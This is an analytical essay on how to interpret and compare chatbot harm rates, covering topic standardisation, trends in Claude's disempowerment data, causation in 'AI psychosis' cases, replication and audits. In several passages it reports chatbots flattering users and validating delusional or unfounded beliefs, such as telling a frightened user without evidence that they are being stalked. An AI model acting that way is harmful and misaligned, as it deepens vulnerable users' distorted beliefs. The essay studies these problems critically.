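Readers of a harm rate usually want to know whether it is higher than another company's or last year's, and why. Both comparisons can mislead even if every rate is accurate, because rates can differ for reasons unrelated to how a chatbot behaves.

### What has to match

Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential and OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania have almost nothing in common except their size, so neither confirms the other.

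| | Claude, 0.076% | ChatGPT, 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | How the chatbot treats the user's beliefs | The user's apparent mental state |
| Classifier | Claude Opus 4.5, after a screener | OpenAI's own methods |
| Unit | Conversations | Users active in a given week |
| Population | Claude.ai consumers in December 2025 | ChatGPT users in 2025 |

A fair comparison of rates needs the same codebook, classifier version, unit and population, or an adjustment for whatever differs. A single mismatch can change the result substantially. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports that nearly half of all messages in the 19-person study by Moore and colleagues contained delusional ideas. Singh's (2026) *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* gives a figure of just over 15%. Both articles describe the same logs,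 but Singh's figure covers only the users' messages, while Futurism's also includes the chatbots' messages.

Companies could match the codebook and classifier fairly easily. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could run them on their own traffic, although everyone would also have to use the same version of the labelling model. Matching the unit only takes a recount. The population is harder to match, because a company can only adjust for the differences it has measured between its users and another company's.

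### Standardising for topic

The usual adjustment is standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates between a town with many old people and a town with few. For chatbots, the adjustment is for topic of conversation instead of age.

Suppose two services have the same rate within each topic, and each conversation has one main topic. The 8% for relationships below is Claude's rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The other two rates are assumptions: 0.5% for software, where Claude's rate is under 1%, and 2% for everything else.

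| Topic | Rate on both services | Share of A's conversations | Share of B's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 8% | 5% | 30% |
| Software | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Everything else | 2% | 55% | 60% |
| Overall rate | | 1.7% | 3.65% |

Service A's overall rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.40 × 0.5% + 0.55 × 2% = 1.7%. Service B's rate is more than twice as high, only because its users talk more about relationships and less about code. To standardise, the researcher applies each service's topic rates to the same mix of topics:

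standardised rate = sum over topics of (share in the common mix × the service's rate for that topic)

With A's mix as the standard, both services have a rate of 1.7%, and the apparent difference disappears.

The raw comparison can even reverse the order of A and B. If B's rate were a quarter lower than A's in every topic, B's overall rate would be 2.74%, still 61% higher than A's. B's standardised rate would be 1.28%, a quarter lower than A's.

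The choice of topic mix matters when neither service has the lower rate on every topic. Suppose B has a rate of 6% for relationships, 1% for software and 2% for everything else. B's standardised rate is then slightly higher than A's on A's mix (1.8% against 1.7%) but lower on B's own mix (3.1% against 3.65%). Researchers should therefore publish the topic rates as well as the standardised figure.

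Researchers should also standardise separately for each label, because the topic with the highest rate depends on the label. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, relationships and lifestyle has a higher rate of disempowerment potential than society and culture, but a lower rate of actualized disempowerment (about 0.57% compared with 0.65%).

Standardisation removes only differences that the topic labels capture. Conversations labelled "relationships" might mostly be about gift ideas on one service and violent partners on another. Standardisation can also remove differences that readers care about, such as a large share of relationship talk that results partly from a company designing its chatbot to be a companion. The standardised rate is better for judging how a chatbot handles a given conversation, and the raw rate is better for judging how often its users are exposed to risk.

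### Why the rate rose in rated conversations

Comparing one service's rates over time raises the same problems. Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They drew about 42,857 conversations from each month from October 2024 through October 2025, and 6,475 from part of November 2025.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% by November. Actualized reality distortion rose to about 1% in August, then partly fell back. The November figures are the least certain, with a 95% margin of about 0.5 percentage points at a rate of 4%, compared with 0.2 for a full month.

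There are several possible explanations, and the data exclude few of them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier changed | The researchers used the same model and prompts for every month | Ruled out |
| Riskier topics became more common | They did, but rates also rose within those topics | Can't explain the whole rise |
| Users became more vulnerable | Signs of vulnerability rose | Possible, though the researchers doubt that people's lives got steadily worse |
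| Users became more willing to disclose problems | Signs of vulnerability would rise in this case too | Possible |
| Different people gave feedback, or rated different things | The share of software conversations fell | Possible |
| New Claude models behaved differently | The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but took months | Possible, but unlikely to be the only cause |

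Standardisation can separate the effect of a changing mix of topics from other effects on the rate. Suppose high-risk topics grow from 20% to 30% of conversations, the rate within them rises from 10% to 15%, and the rate elsewhere stays at 1%. The overall rate then rises from 2.8% to 5.2%. With the original mix of topics, it would have risen to 3.8%, so 1.0 of the 2.4 percentage points doesn't depend on the change in topics. In the Claude data, the rate rose within high-risk topics, so some increase would remain after this adjustment. But the topics are broad, and people may have moved from mild problems to serious ones within "mental health".

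The explanation based on feedback is plausible because better models give users fewer basic failures, such as broken code, to complain about, so other conversations become a larger share of the ratings. In the monthly figures, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If this happened only because people submitted fewer complaints about conversations without signs of disempowerment, the total number of ratings fell by about 10%, which would raise a rate of 4% to only about 4.4%.

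The timing doesn't fit well either. Most of the improvement in ratings came between December 2024 and April 2025, when the share of thumbs up rose from 72.8% to 81.7%. The sharp rise in disempowerment potential came later. A different change in who gives feedback could still explain that rise, for instance if more people who used Claude for emotional support started rating its responses.

It is also hard to tell whether new models caused the rise. They could cause even a gradual rise, because users may take months to change how they use a new model. But Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Sycophantic validation is the most common way reality distortion potential arises, so new models seem a less likely cause, unless Anthropic's measurements miss what happens in long conversations.

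Anthropic could test the effect of a new model by randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one during the same weeks. The two groups would then start out with the same topics, willingness to disclose and feedback habits, apart from chance differences. Anthropic could also label a new random sample of ordinary traffic every month to find out whether the rate is rising there.

### Do users prefer these conversations?

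Across all months, 79.8% of rated conversations received a thumbs up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. One worrying explanation is that people like a chatbot that agrees with them or makes decisions for them. If so, a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse.

Topic doesn't explain this result, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics. Time might explain a little of it. Ratings and disempowerment potential both rose over time, so flagged conversations come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, this alone would put their approval about 0.9 percentage points above average. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this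 effect.

Selection is harder to rule out, because many flagged conversations run to dozens of exchanges and a user who dislikes the replies can leave long before that. The users who stay would then be the satisfied ones, even if nobody preferred distorted replies. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

The approval results for actualized disempowerment partly follow from its definition. Approval was below average for action distortion, which the labeller counts only if the user shows something like regret. It was above average for reality distortion, which requires no regret. The paper also reports low approval for actualized value judgment distortion, but the researchers had found no positive examples to test that classifier on, so this result may come from false positives.

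Another analysis compares each topic's popularity in a month with how often its conversations were flagged. The correlation is 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development, where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions. These correlations prove little, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same 14 months will have a correlation close to 1. Correlating the month-to-month changes would be a better test.

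The paper's most useful evidence on preferences comes from an experiment that varied only the reply to each user message. The researchers wrote 360 test conversations with Claude's help and generated 32 possible replies to each. They then chose among the replies using a preference model, an AI model that predicts which replies people would favour. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering replies.

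This suggests that such training might not discourage disempowering replies, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the training rewards them. The preference model had also learned to value honesty and harmlessness, so its choices may differ from those of users who click thumbs up.

### Testing the word "induced"

The summary line of the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) refers to "AI-induced psychological harm". The word "induced" makes a causal claim, that the person would not have come to the same harm without the chatbot. For any one person:

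effect = what happened with the chatbot − what would have happened without it

Conversation logs can show at most an association, such as more delusional talk among people who use a chatbot heavily, because they cannot record what would have happened without the chatbot.

The association could also reflect reverse causation, in which a person's condition leads them to use the chatbot more. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, have a flood of ideas and type to a chatbot all night. The log would show long sessions and grandiose beliefs even if the mania caused the sessions. Loneliness may also lead people to talk to a chatbot more.

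Prior illness can also be a confounder, something that affects both chatbot use and the outcome. Suppose 1% of a million users are in the early stages of a psychotic illness, and they are six times as likely as others to use the chatbot heavily. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk of a psychotic episode.

| | Heavy users | Episodes | Light users | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
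| Early illness (20% have an episode) | 3,000 | 600 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| No illness (0.01% have an episode) | 49,500 | 5 | 940,500 | 94 |
| Total | 52,500 | 605 | 947,500 | 1,494 |
| Rate | | 1.15% | | 0.16% |

Heavy users are about seven times as likely to have an episode, although the chatbot caused none of the episodes. Comparing people within each row removes the difference, just as comparing conversations within a topic did for services A and B. But chat logs don't include a reliable diagnosis, and a person in the early stages of an illness may not have been diagnosed yet.

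Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one medical centre were first-episode patients. That could mean that chatbots cause psychosis, or that people began discussing their delusions with a chatbot when their illness was already emerging. Mills Rodrigo mentions anecdotal evidence that people without existing conditions can also develop delusions, but an undiagnosed illness is hard to rule out afterwards.

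Logs show the order of events within a conversation, which is useful evidence. In most of the reality distortion patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe, the user asks for validation, Claude provides it, and the user builds a more elaborate belief on the answer. Claude's replies plausibly contributed, but the belief might also have grown without them, since delusions can escalate without a chatbot. Jared Moore, who led the 19-person study, was appropriately cautious when he told Futurism that chatbots seem to encourage delusional spirals "or at least play a role in" them.

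The term "amplifying factors" needs the same caution. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with signs of vulnerability, attachment or dependence, but this doesn't show that those factors increased it. The same model also rated both the factors and the disempowerment potential in each conversation, so an alarming tone could have raised both ratings.

Some criticisms don't depend on causation. If a chatbot tells a frightened user, without any evidence, that strangers are definitely stalking them, the reply is bad whether or not the user already believed it. Researchers can count such replies from logs alone.

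### A log study and a trial side by side

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined log analysis with a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in more detail. In both papers, the researchers look for affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names.

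| Part | Size | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of ChatGPT use | Over 3 million conversations | How common affective cues are, and among whom |
| Tracking heavy voice users | About 6,000 people over three months | Whether their use changed, but not why |
| Survey | 4,076 responses | How people who chose to answer see ChatGPT |
| Randomised trial | 981 people over 28 days | The effects of the type of chatbot and the conversation task |

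OpenAI analysed the logs with 25 automated classifiers, and no human read the conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence, and their results determined which of 20 narrower ones to run. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected their cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

The cues were also concentrated in a small group of users. Even among the heavy voice users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average could easily hide a change in that group.

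The logs alone would give reason to suspect that voice makes people more emotionally involved. In the trial, researchers tested this by randomly assigning participants to text, a voice with a neutral personality or a voice with a more engaging one. They also assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and gave them questionnaires about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

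The trial found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. These cues were more common in ChatGPT's messages in text than in either voice mode. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice, which would explain the large difference in the logs.

This is a good example of how selection can create a strong association, but it doesn't prove that voice is harmless. Almost 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and the researchers chose the chatbot's voice and, for many participants, the topics. The effect could be different for someone who seeks out a voice companion and talks to it for hours.

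In the trial, people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so this result has the same weakness as an association in a log. Participants who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), as we would expect if socialising less led people to use it more. The link between longer use and a fall in socialising was stronger, at −0.22, but a difficult month could cause both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people felt at the start, but this can't account for what happened to them later.

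Time spent also complicates the comparison between voice and text. After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness and dependence among voice users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. But the assigned mode affected how long people spent, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice but above average for text, so the adjustment compares typical voice users with keener text users, which partly undoes the randomisation. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for use would avoid this.

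Dropout and the lack of a group without a chatbot also limit the trial's conclusions. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished, and those who quit may have differed between groups. Participants were on average less lonely after four weeks but socialised less, and the researchers acknowledge that, with no such group for comparison, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial was also far too small to measure effects on severe harm. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of 981 people, on average, would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups. A company could reach that size by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its users, but Phang and colleagues argue that people should give informed consent before joining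 experiments on emotional well-being.

### From a rate to a number of cases

A rate below 0.1% sounds small, so researchers often multiply it by the number of conversations or users. Sharma and colleagues did this to estimate that 100 million conversations would include 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 involving severe user vulnerability. The multiplication is correct, but any error in the rate carries over to the total.

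The assumed 100 million conversations a day is probably low for ChatGPT, but the figure of 76,000 could still be an overestimate if the rate is too high. The earlier corrections for labelling errors gave rates from about 0.003% to 0.092%, depending on the classifier's assumed accuracy. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates give about 3,000 to 92,000 conversations a day.

Applying Claude's rate to another chatbot adds uncertainty. Services A and B had identical rates within every topic, but B's overall rate was 2.15 times A's because its mix of topics was different. If severe cases varied in the same way, moving from a service like A to one like B would raise the estimate from 76,000 to about 163,000. The other chatbot might also respond better or worse than Claude to the same message, and adjusting for topic would not reveal that difference.

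Extrapolating within the population that the researchers sampled is safer. Mills Rodrigo cites estimates of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If they averaged one conversation a day, then at the published rate about 14,000 to 23,000 conversations a day would have severe reality distortion potential. The average of one conversation a day is still a guess, which Anthropic could replace with its own count.

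These totals count flagged conversations, not people, and one user can have several. They also include conversations with people whose beliefs didn't change or who would have become ill anyway, so they don't measure how much harm the chatbot caused.

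## Having others confirm the finding

The published harm rates come from the people who designed the measurement, many of whom work for the company that runs the chatbot. Outsiders can test a rate in several ways, from redoing the arithmetic to comparing the rate with medical records. A rate can pass one test and fail another, because each test exposes different mistakes.

### Five kinds of check

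The table applies five checks to Sharma and colleagues' finding that 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe reality distortion potential.

| Check | What it could show to be wrong | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis on the same labels | The arithmetic, the code or an unreported exclusion | Whether the labels are right |
| Relabel the same conversations with other people or another model | The labels | Whether the week of the sample was typical |
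| Draw a new sample from Claude.ai | The idea that the rate holds beyond 12 to 19 December 2025 | Mistakes that the labeller makes every time |
| Apply the same codebook to another service | The idea that chatbots in general have a similar rate | Whether the figure for Claude is right |
| Compare it with a different kind of evidence, such as interviews or medical records | The assumption that flagged conversations go together with harm | The exact rate |

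Only a new sample or another service provides new data, so only those two checks are replications in the strict sense.

A replication that uses the same classifier can repeat its mistakes. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly flags 1% of the conversations it reads in December, it will probably wrongly flag a similar share in June. A second result of 0.076% would then show that the error is stable.

Even if nothing has changed, two samples will give slightly different rates. The approximate margin for the difference is

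1.96 × rate × √(1 / cases in the first sample + 1 / cases in the second)

The Claude study found about 1,140 cases. At the same rate, a new sample of 250,000 conversations should contain about 190, with a margin of 0.012 percentage points. A count of about 160 to 220 would be consistent with that rate. A count of 300 would need explaining, but it wouldn't prove the first study wrong, because Claude or its users might have changed since.

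### Why outsiders seldom repeat these studies

The main obstacle to confirming a finding is that the companies hold the conversations, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Outsiders can read the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or use public collections of conversations, whose users differ from those of the ordinary apps.

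Even published company studies leave out numbers that a second team would need. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses Bing Copilot conversations that Microsoft can't release. For several measures, such as messages per conversation, it gives only the change relative to the first day. A second team could compare the direction of the trend but not the level.

Once conversations are deleted, no one can relabel them. For future researchers, a company could keep its labels and totals, along with a smaller set of conversations whose users have agreed to long-term storage. Keeping every private chat for this purpose would be a bad solution.

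Companies also retire models, which makes a study harder to repeat. Once Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.5, nobody will be able to run the same labeller, even with the same prompts. Sonnet 4.5 handled most of the sampled conversations, so its withdrawal will prevent anyone from collecting new conversations with the same chatbot. A study two years later would have to replace both models, and it would be hard to tell which replacement had changed the rate.

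The companies also choose the questions and have a financial stake in the answers. This can bias the published record even if every published number is accurate. If a company measures ten kinds of harm and publishes the three with reassuring results, readers won't know about the other seven. Outside researchers can have a stake too, since someone known for warning about chatbots may prefer a high rate. But when they use public data, a critic can rerun their analysis. Microsoft's researchers released their code and labels for the WildChat part of their study, which makes that part much easier to check than the Copilot part.

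### How an analyst's choices can produce a finding

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new model has reduced reality distortion. The analyst labels 100,000 conversations from before the change and 100,000 from after it.

| Threshold | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 1,600 | 1,620 | +1% |
| Moderate or worse | 480 | 470 | −2% |
| Severe | 80 | 54 | −33% |

The analyst could truthfully report that severe cases fell by a third. If the true rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A critic could use the same data to claim that the new model made no difference.

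The 2.5% is misleading if the analyst chose the threshold after seeing the results. Three kinds of distortion and three thresholds give nine possible comparisons. If these were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%. The real chance would be somewhat lower because the thresholds overlap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% standard by the number of comparisons, so each result must have a probability below 0.56%. The fall in severe cases does not meet this stricter standard.

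Choices about categories can also affect the measured rate. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treat Claude as an authority, but they acknowledge that their classifier also flagged conversations in which the user dominated Claude, for example by demanding that it call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the 539 flagged conversations in that analysis. An analyst could raise or lower the rate by keeping or dropping these conversations depending on the result.

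Preregistration limits this freedom. Before seeing the results, researchers file a dated plan in a public registry and commit to following it. For a harm rate, the plan should specify:

- the label, the severity threshold and the rule for combining labels
- the exact classifier and prompt
- the population, dates, exclusions and sample size
- the unit, such as conversations or users
- the main comparison and the method for correcting labelling errors

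Researchers can still explore the data for patterns they didn't expect, as long as they report those separately. Many of the most useful discoveries in chat logs will probably come from exploring this way, and a later study can test them on new conversations.

A company has an unusual opportunity to cheat because it can look at its logs before it files its study plan. It can avoid suspicion by registering a study of conversations that haven't happened yet. If it files the plan in May for a sample from June, nobody could have chosen the threshold to suit the results.

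Preregistration can't improve a poor codebook, and readers may miss a questionable choice in a long plan. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology studies, recommends that every study also report the "Simplest Valid Analysis", the simplest one that properly tests the claim. For a rare harm, the share of conversations flagged is simple but often invalid, because most of the flags may be false alarms. The number of flagged conversations that people confirmed would be better, because it gives a lower bound on the number of cases.

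### Attempts to repeat log findings

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, but no one outside the original team seems to have published results from running them on WildChat or any other logs. Outsiders don't have the Claude traffic needed to repeat the finding, so the lack of a published replication is not evidence against it.

Running the prompts on WildChat would still be worthwhile, because people are allowed to read its conversations. They could check every flagged conversation and a sample of the rest, which would show how often the prompts produce false alarms on real conversations. Nobody can currently check this on the main Claude sample. At a rate of 0.076%, the 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat's first full release would contain about 790 severe cases, though the true number could be very different because WildChat has different users and older OpenAI models.

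Outsiders could also compare services. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. At a rate of 0.076%, the collection would include about 110 severe cases, an average of 22 per service. The margin of error for 22 cases is about 42% either way. Selection is a bigger problem, since someone who fears that his neighbours are spying on him may not want to publish the conversation. Moore and colleagues have released a tool that applies their codebook for delusional spirals, so researchers with suitable logs could also apply a second set of definitions.

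*Adopt ≠ Adapt* gives the clearest example of findings from chat logs that fail on new data, though it studied ordinary chatbot use rather than harm. It looked for trends among Copilot users from April to September 2024, then repeated the analysis on WildChat.

| Measure | Copilot | WildChat | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that ask for written text | 6.1% to 11.6% | 22.8% to 55.3% | Yes |
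| Share that look up a simple fact | 62.4% to 49.2% | 32.2% to 16.6% | Yes |
| Share that gather information on a complex question | 12.7% to 19.2% | 22.7% to 11.3% | No |
| Messages per conversation | Rose about 1.5 times | Fell slightly | No |

More active Copilot users also sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences. WildChat showed no such consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that WildChat contains too many experienced "power users" to represent typical chatbot use. That is plausible, but Copilot was attached to a search engine, so its users may be unusual too. The WildChat data also began in March 2023, and its hashed IP addresses identify users unreliably. Any of these differences could explain a failed replication.

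One of the successful repetitions also relies on an unreliable label. The share of completed tasks rose on both services, but two people who checked this label agreed on only 62% of conversations, for a kappa of 0.25. The classifier's kappa was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other. In WildChat, the classifier often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no real task and had typed only something like "Hi". The researchers therefore treat the measure as a sign of how concrete the task was. Both trends may be real, but finding them on two services does not show that the classifier was measuring task completion.

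Other researchers have reused an existing codebook without attempting a strict replication. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies prompts and categories from earlier large-scale research on ChatGPT to Australian conversations in WildChat. It compares the results with those for other countries and with OpenAI's global figures. The paper warns that these sources may differ in their users, dates and classification methods, so a difference between the Australian and global results could have several causes.

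Very few people have been able to try reproducing a harm rate on new logs, and no published attempt appears to have failed.

### Outside teams on Claude data

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies of Claude conversations, which it believes no AI company had done before. The teams used Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the terms.

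| Team | Question | Early result | Share of categories redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab | How do people and Claude divide the work? | People usually direct it, and often bring high-stakes tasks | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab | How do people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour? | A warm Claude went together with more positive users, and refusals with pushback | 3.33% | 3.85% |
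| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | How much time do coding agents save? | Newer models seem to save more | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), reports that people led the work in 72% of conversations. It also classes 56% of "assessable" conversations as consequential, meaning the task affected others or was hard to undo. Anthropic summarises this as over half of Claude conversations, without saying that the figure covers only those the classifier could assess. Oxford and METR had not finished their papers when Anthropic described their results.

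None of the teams tried to replicate a harm rate, although one of these samples was large enough to detect a substantial change in the 0.076% rate. The pilot is still the best available example of how outsiders might replicate one.

The teams had real freedom in some respects and none in others.

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the teams | Anthropic, which picked groups it already knew and trusted |
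| Writing the questions | The teams, with technical help and a legal and privacy review from Anthropic |
| Drawing the sample and paying for the runs | Anthropic |
| Labelling | Claude |
| Deciding which results the teams received | Anthropic's Societal Impacts team |
| Drawing conclusions | The teams, after Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy |

Under the agreements, Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, misuse, confidential information and research accuracy, so the teams were free to publish unflattering findings. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the teams described its tool. It also released the same results to the public, so anyone can rerun the teams' calculations on the totals, but nobody outside Anthropic can relabel the conversations.

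Anthropic says it redacted categories that described how people got around its safeguards, and shared most of those that showed other misuse. A redaction rate of 4.28% in a sample of 250,000 conversations removes about 10,700 of them, which is 56 times the roughly 190 severe reality distortion cases expected in a sample of that size. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid such cases, but a low overall redaction rate can't rule it out when the harm is this rare. An outside reviewer could rule it out by examining the redacted categories.

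Anthropic also removed one of Oxford's questions completely, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude data, which has less casual and creative use. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions repeatedly over several weeks after seeing Claude results, but the teams could not. This prevented them from adjusting a question until it gave an attractive answer, but also from fixing questions that worked poorly.

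In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used coding sessions from seven METR staff members and checked 100 messages by hand to make sure that people, not AI agents, had written them. The pilot gave METR a far larger sample, but METR could not make this check because the teams did not read the conversations. METR did compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. A team measuring harm would need a similar outside standard.

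Anthropic warns strongly against using the tool's open-ended categories to estimate how common a harm is. If told to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The prompt also encourages it to name harmful behaviour, which can make an ordinary category sound alarming. Running the tool twice on the same conversations gives different groups. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, with an option for "nothing notable".

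These technical reasons are sound, though a company has an obvious interest in discouraging alarming figures. The same reasons apply to reassuring findings. Anthropic's published accuracy figures are for labels of a conversation's topic, and the company says they shouldn't be used to support labels for Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions.

The teams' questions and conclusions were fairly independent, but the data and labels were not. Anthropic could make the work more independent without showing anyone private chats, for instance by letting a team choose another company's model as the labeller and run it on Anthropic's servers.

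### What an audit could add

Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier. Meta publishes estimates of the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that are of rule-breaking content. Outsiders can't recalculate these estimates because they can't see what everyone views. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine the figures in its report for the last quarter of 2021. In 2022 EY concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria and that they were fairly stated.

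EY's conclusion rules out some serious problems, such as a made-up total or a calculation that departs from the published method. But Meta had written the criteria, so if its definition of hate speech was too narrow, it could apply that definition perfectly and still report a rate that many people would consider too low. In 2019, a group of academics had separately reviewed whether Meta's measures were meaningful, which takes different skills from checking a calculation.

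A chatbot audit could follow the same division. Accountants would check that the company drew the sample as described, used the stated classifier, and counted every flag. Clinicians would judge whether the codebook makes sense and relabel some conversations. The clinicians' part is harder with chatbots than with social media, where many posts are already public. To read private conversations, they would need users' permission, or a secure system that the users had accepted in advance.

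The pilot included an outside audit, but it tested only privacy. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released categories and failed, though they linked one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially. This should protect people better, but it will also make rare harms less likely to appear as separate categories. That is another reason to measure rare harms with fixed labels.

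### What clinical records can and can't confirm

Medical records include diagnoses, earlier episodes and what happened to the person afterwards, which chat logs usually lack. The 61% figure for first-episode patients comes from *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 preprint. The researchers searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters read the notes.

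| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| Rated as experiencing AI psychosis | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatting with one | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

A keyword count alone would have given 73 cases, 2.6 times the 28 that the raters accepted. Of those 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups. Because there were so few patients, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 42% to 76%.

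The raters classed AI as an "amplifier" for 18 of the 28 patients. The researchers say it most often worsened an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas. Since 17 of the 28 were first-episode patients, at least seven of those must also have been "amplifier" cases.

The study also reports that most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly flattering model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was to blame. About 55% of the search period falls after the release, so more than half of the cases would fall there even if they occurred at a constant rate. Chatbot use also grew, and doctors may have become more likely to write "ChatGPT" in a patient's notes.

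Researchers in Denmark reviewed psychiatric notes and identified 38 patients with documented harm from chatbots, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, doctors in that hospital system don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the study found only patients who happened to mention them. The researchers say there are many more cases, but accept that the patients they found might have got worse without a chatbot.

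These studies make it more believable that the delusional conversations in logs sometimes involve serious illness. They can't verify a rate estimated from logs, because they count patients rather than users flagged from their conversations. If a hospital served an area with a million weekly ChatGPT users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% would mean that 700 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The Vanderbilt raters found 28 patients in 40 months. These figures don't contradict each other, since many of the 700 might never see a doctor, might not mention ChatGPT or might have an illness unrelated to it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether those users have psychosis or delusions associated with AI. Even if the hospital had found ten times as many patients, that wouldn't confirm the 0.07%.

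Linking the two kinds of evidence for the same people would be much more useful. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) does this for depression by matching participants' answers to a symptom questionnaire with their ChatGPT histories. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study with Stanford that will examine patients' chat logs. Dated logs and medical notes together could at least show whether heavy chatbot use began before the first symptoms.

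Such a study could also test a classifier. If the classifier flagged 120 of 200 patients with psychosis and 20 of 2,000 similar users without psychosis, it would detect 60% of the patients and wrongly flag 1% of the others. Those figures might not hold for all ChatGPT users, because people who have reached a psychiatrist are probably more ill than most people a company flags. But they would be a better test of whether the label corresponds to illness than agreement between two AI models.

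### When a second service reports a different rate

Suppose another company applies the Claude codebook to its own chatbot, service B, and reports a rate of 0.20%, which is 2.6 times Claude's 0.076%. Critics might conclude that B is more dangerous, while the company might reply that its classifier is better at finding cases.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. If the 0.20% comes from two cases in 1,000 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.73% and includes Claude's rate. If it comes from 1,000 cases in 500,000 conversations, chance can't explain the gap.

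The companies should also compare their procedures. If B's classifier runs on every conversation instead of only those that pass a screener, it has many more chances for false alarms. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 800 would be enough to produce the whole gap.

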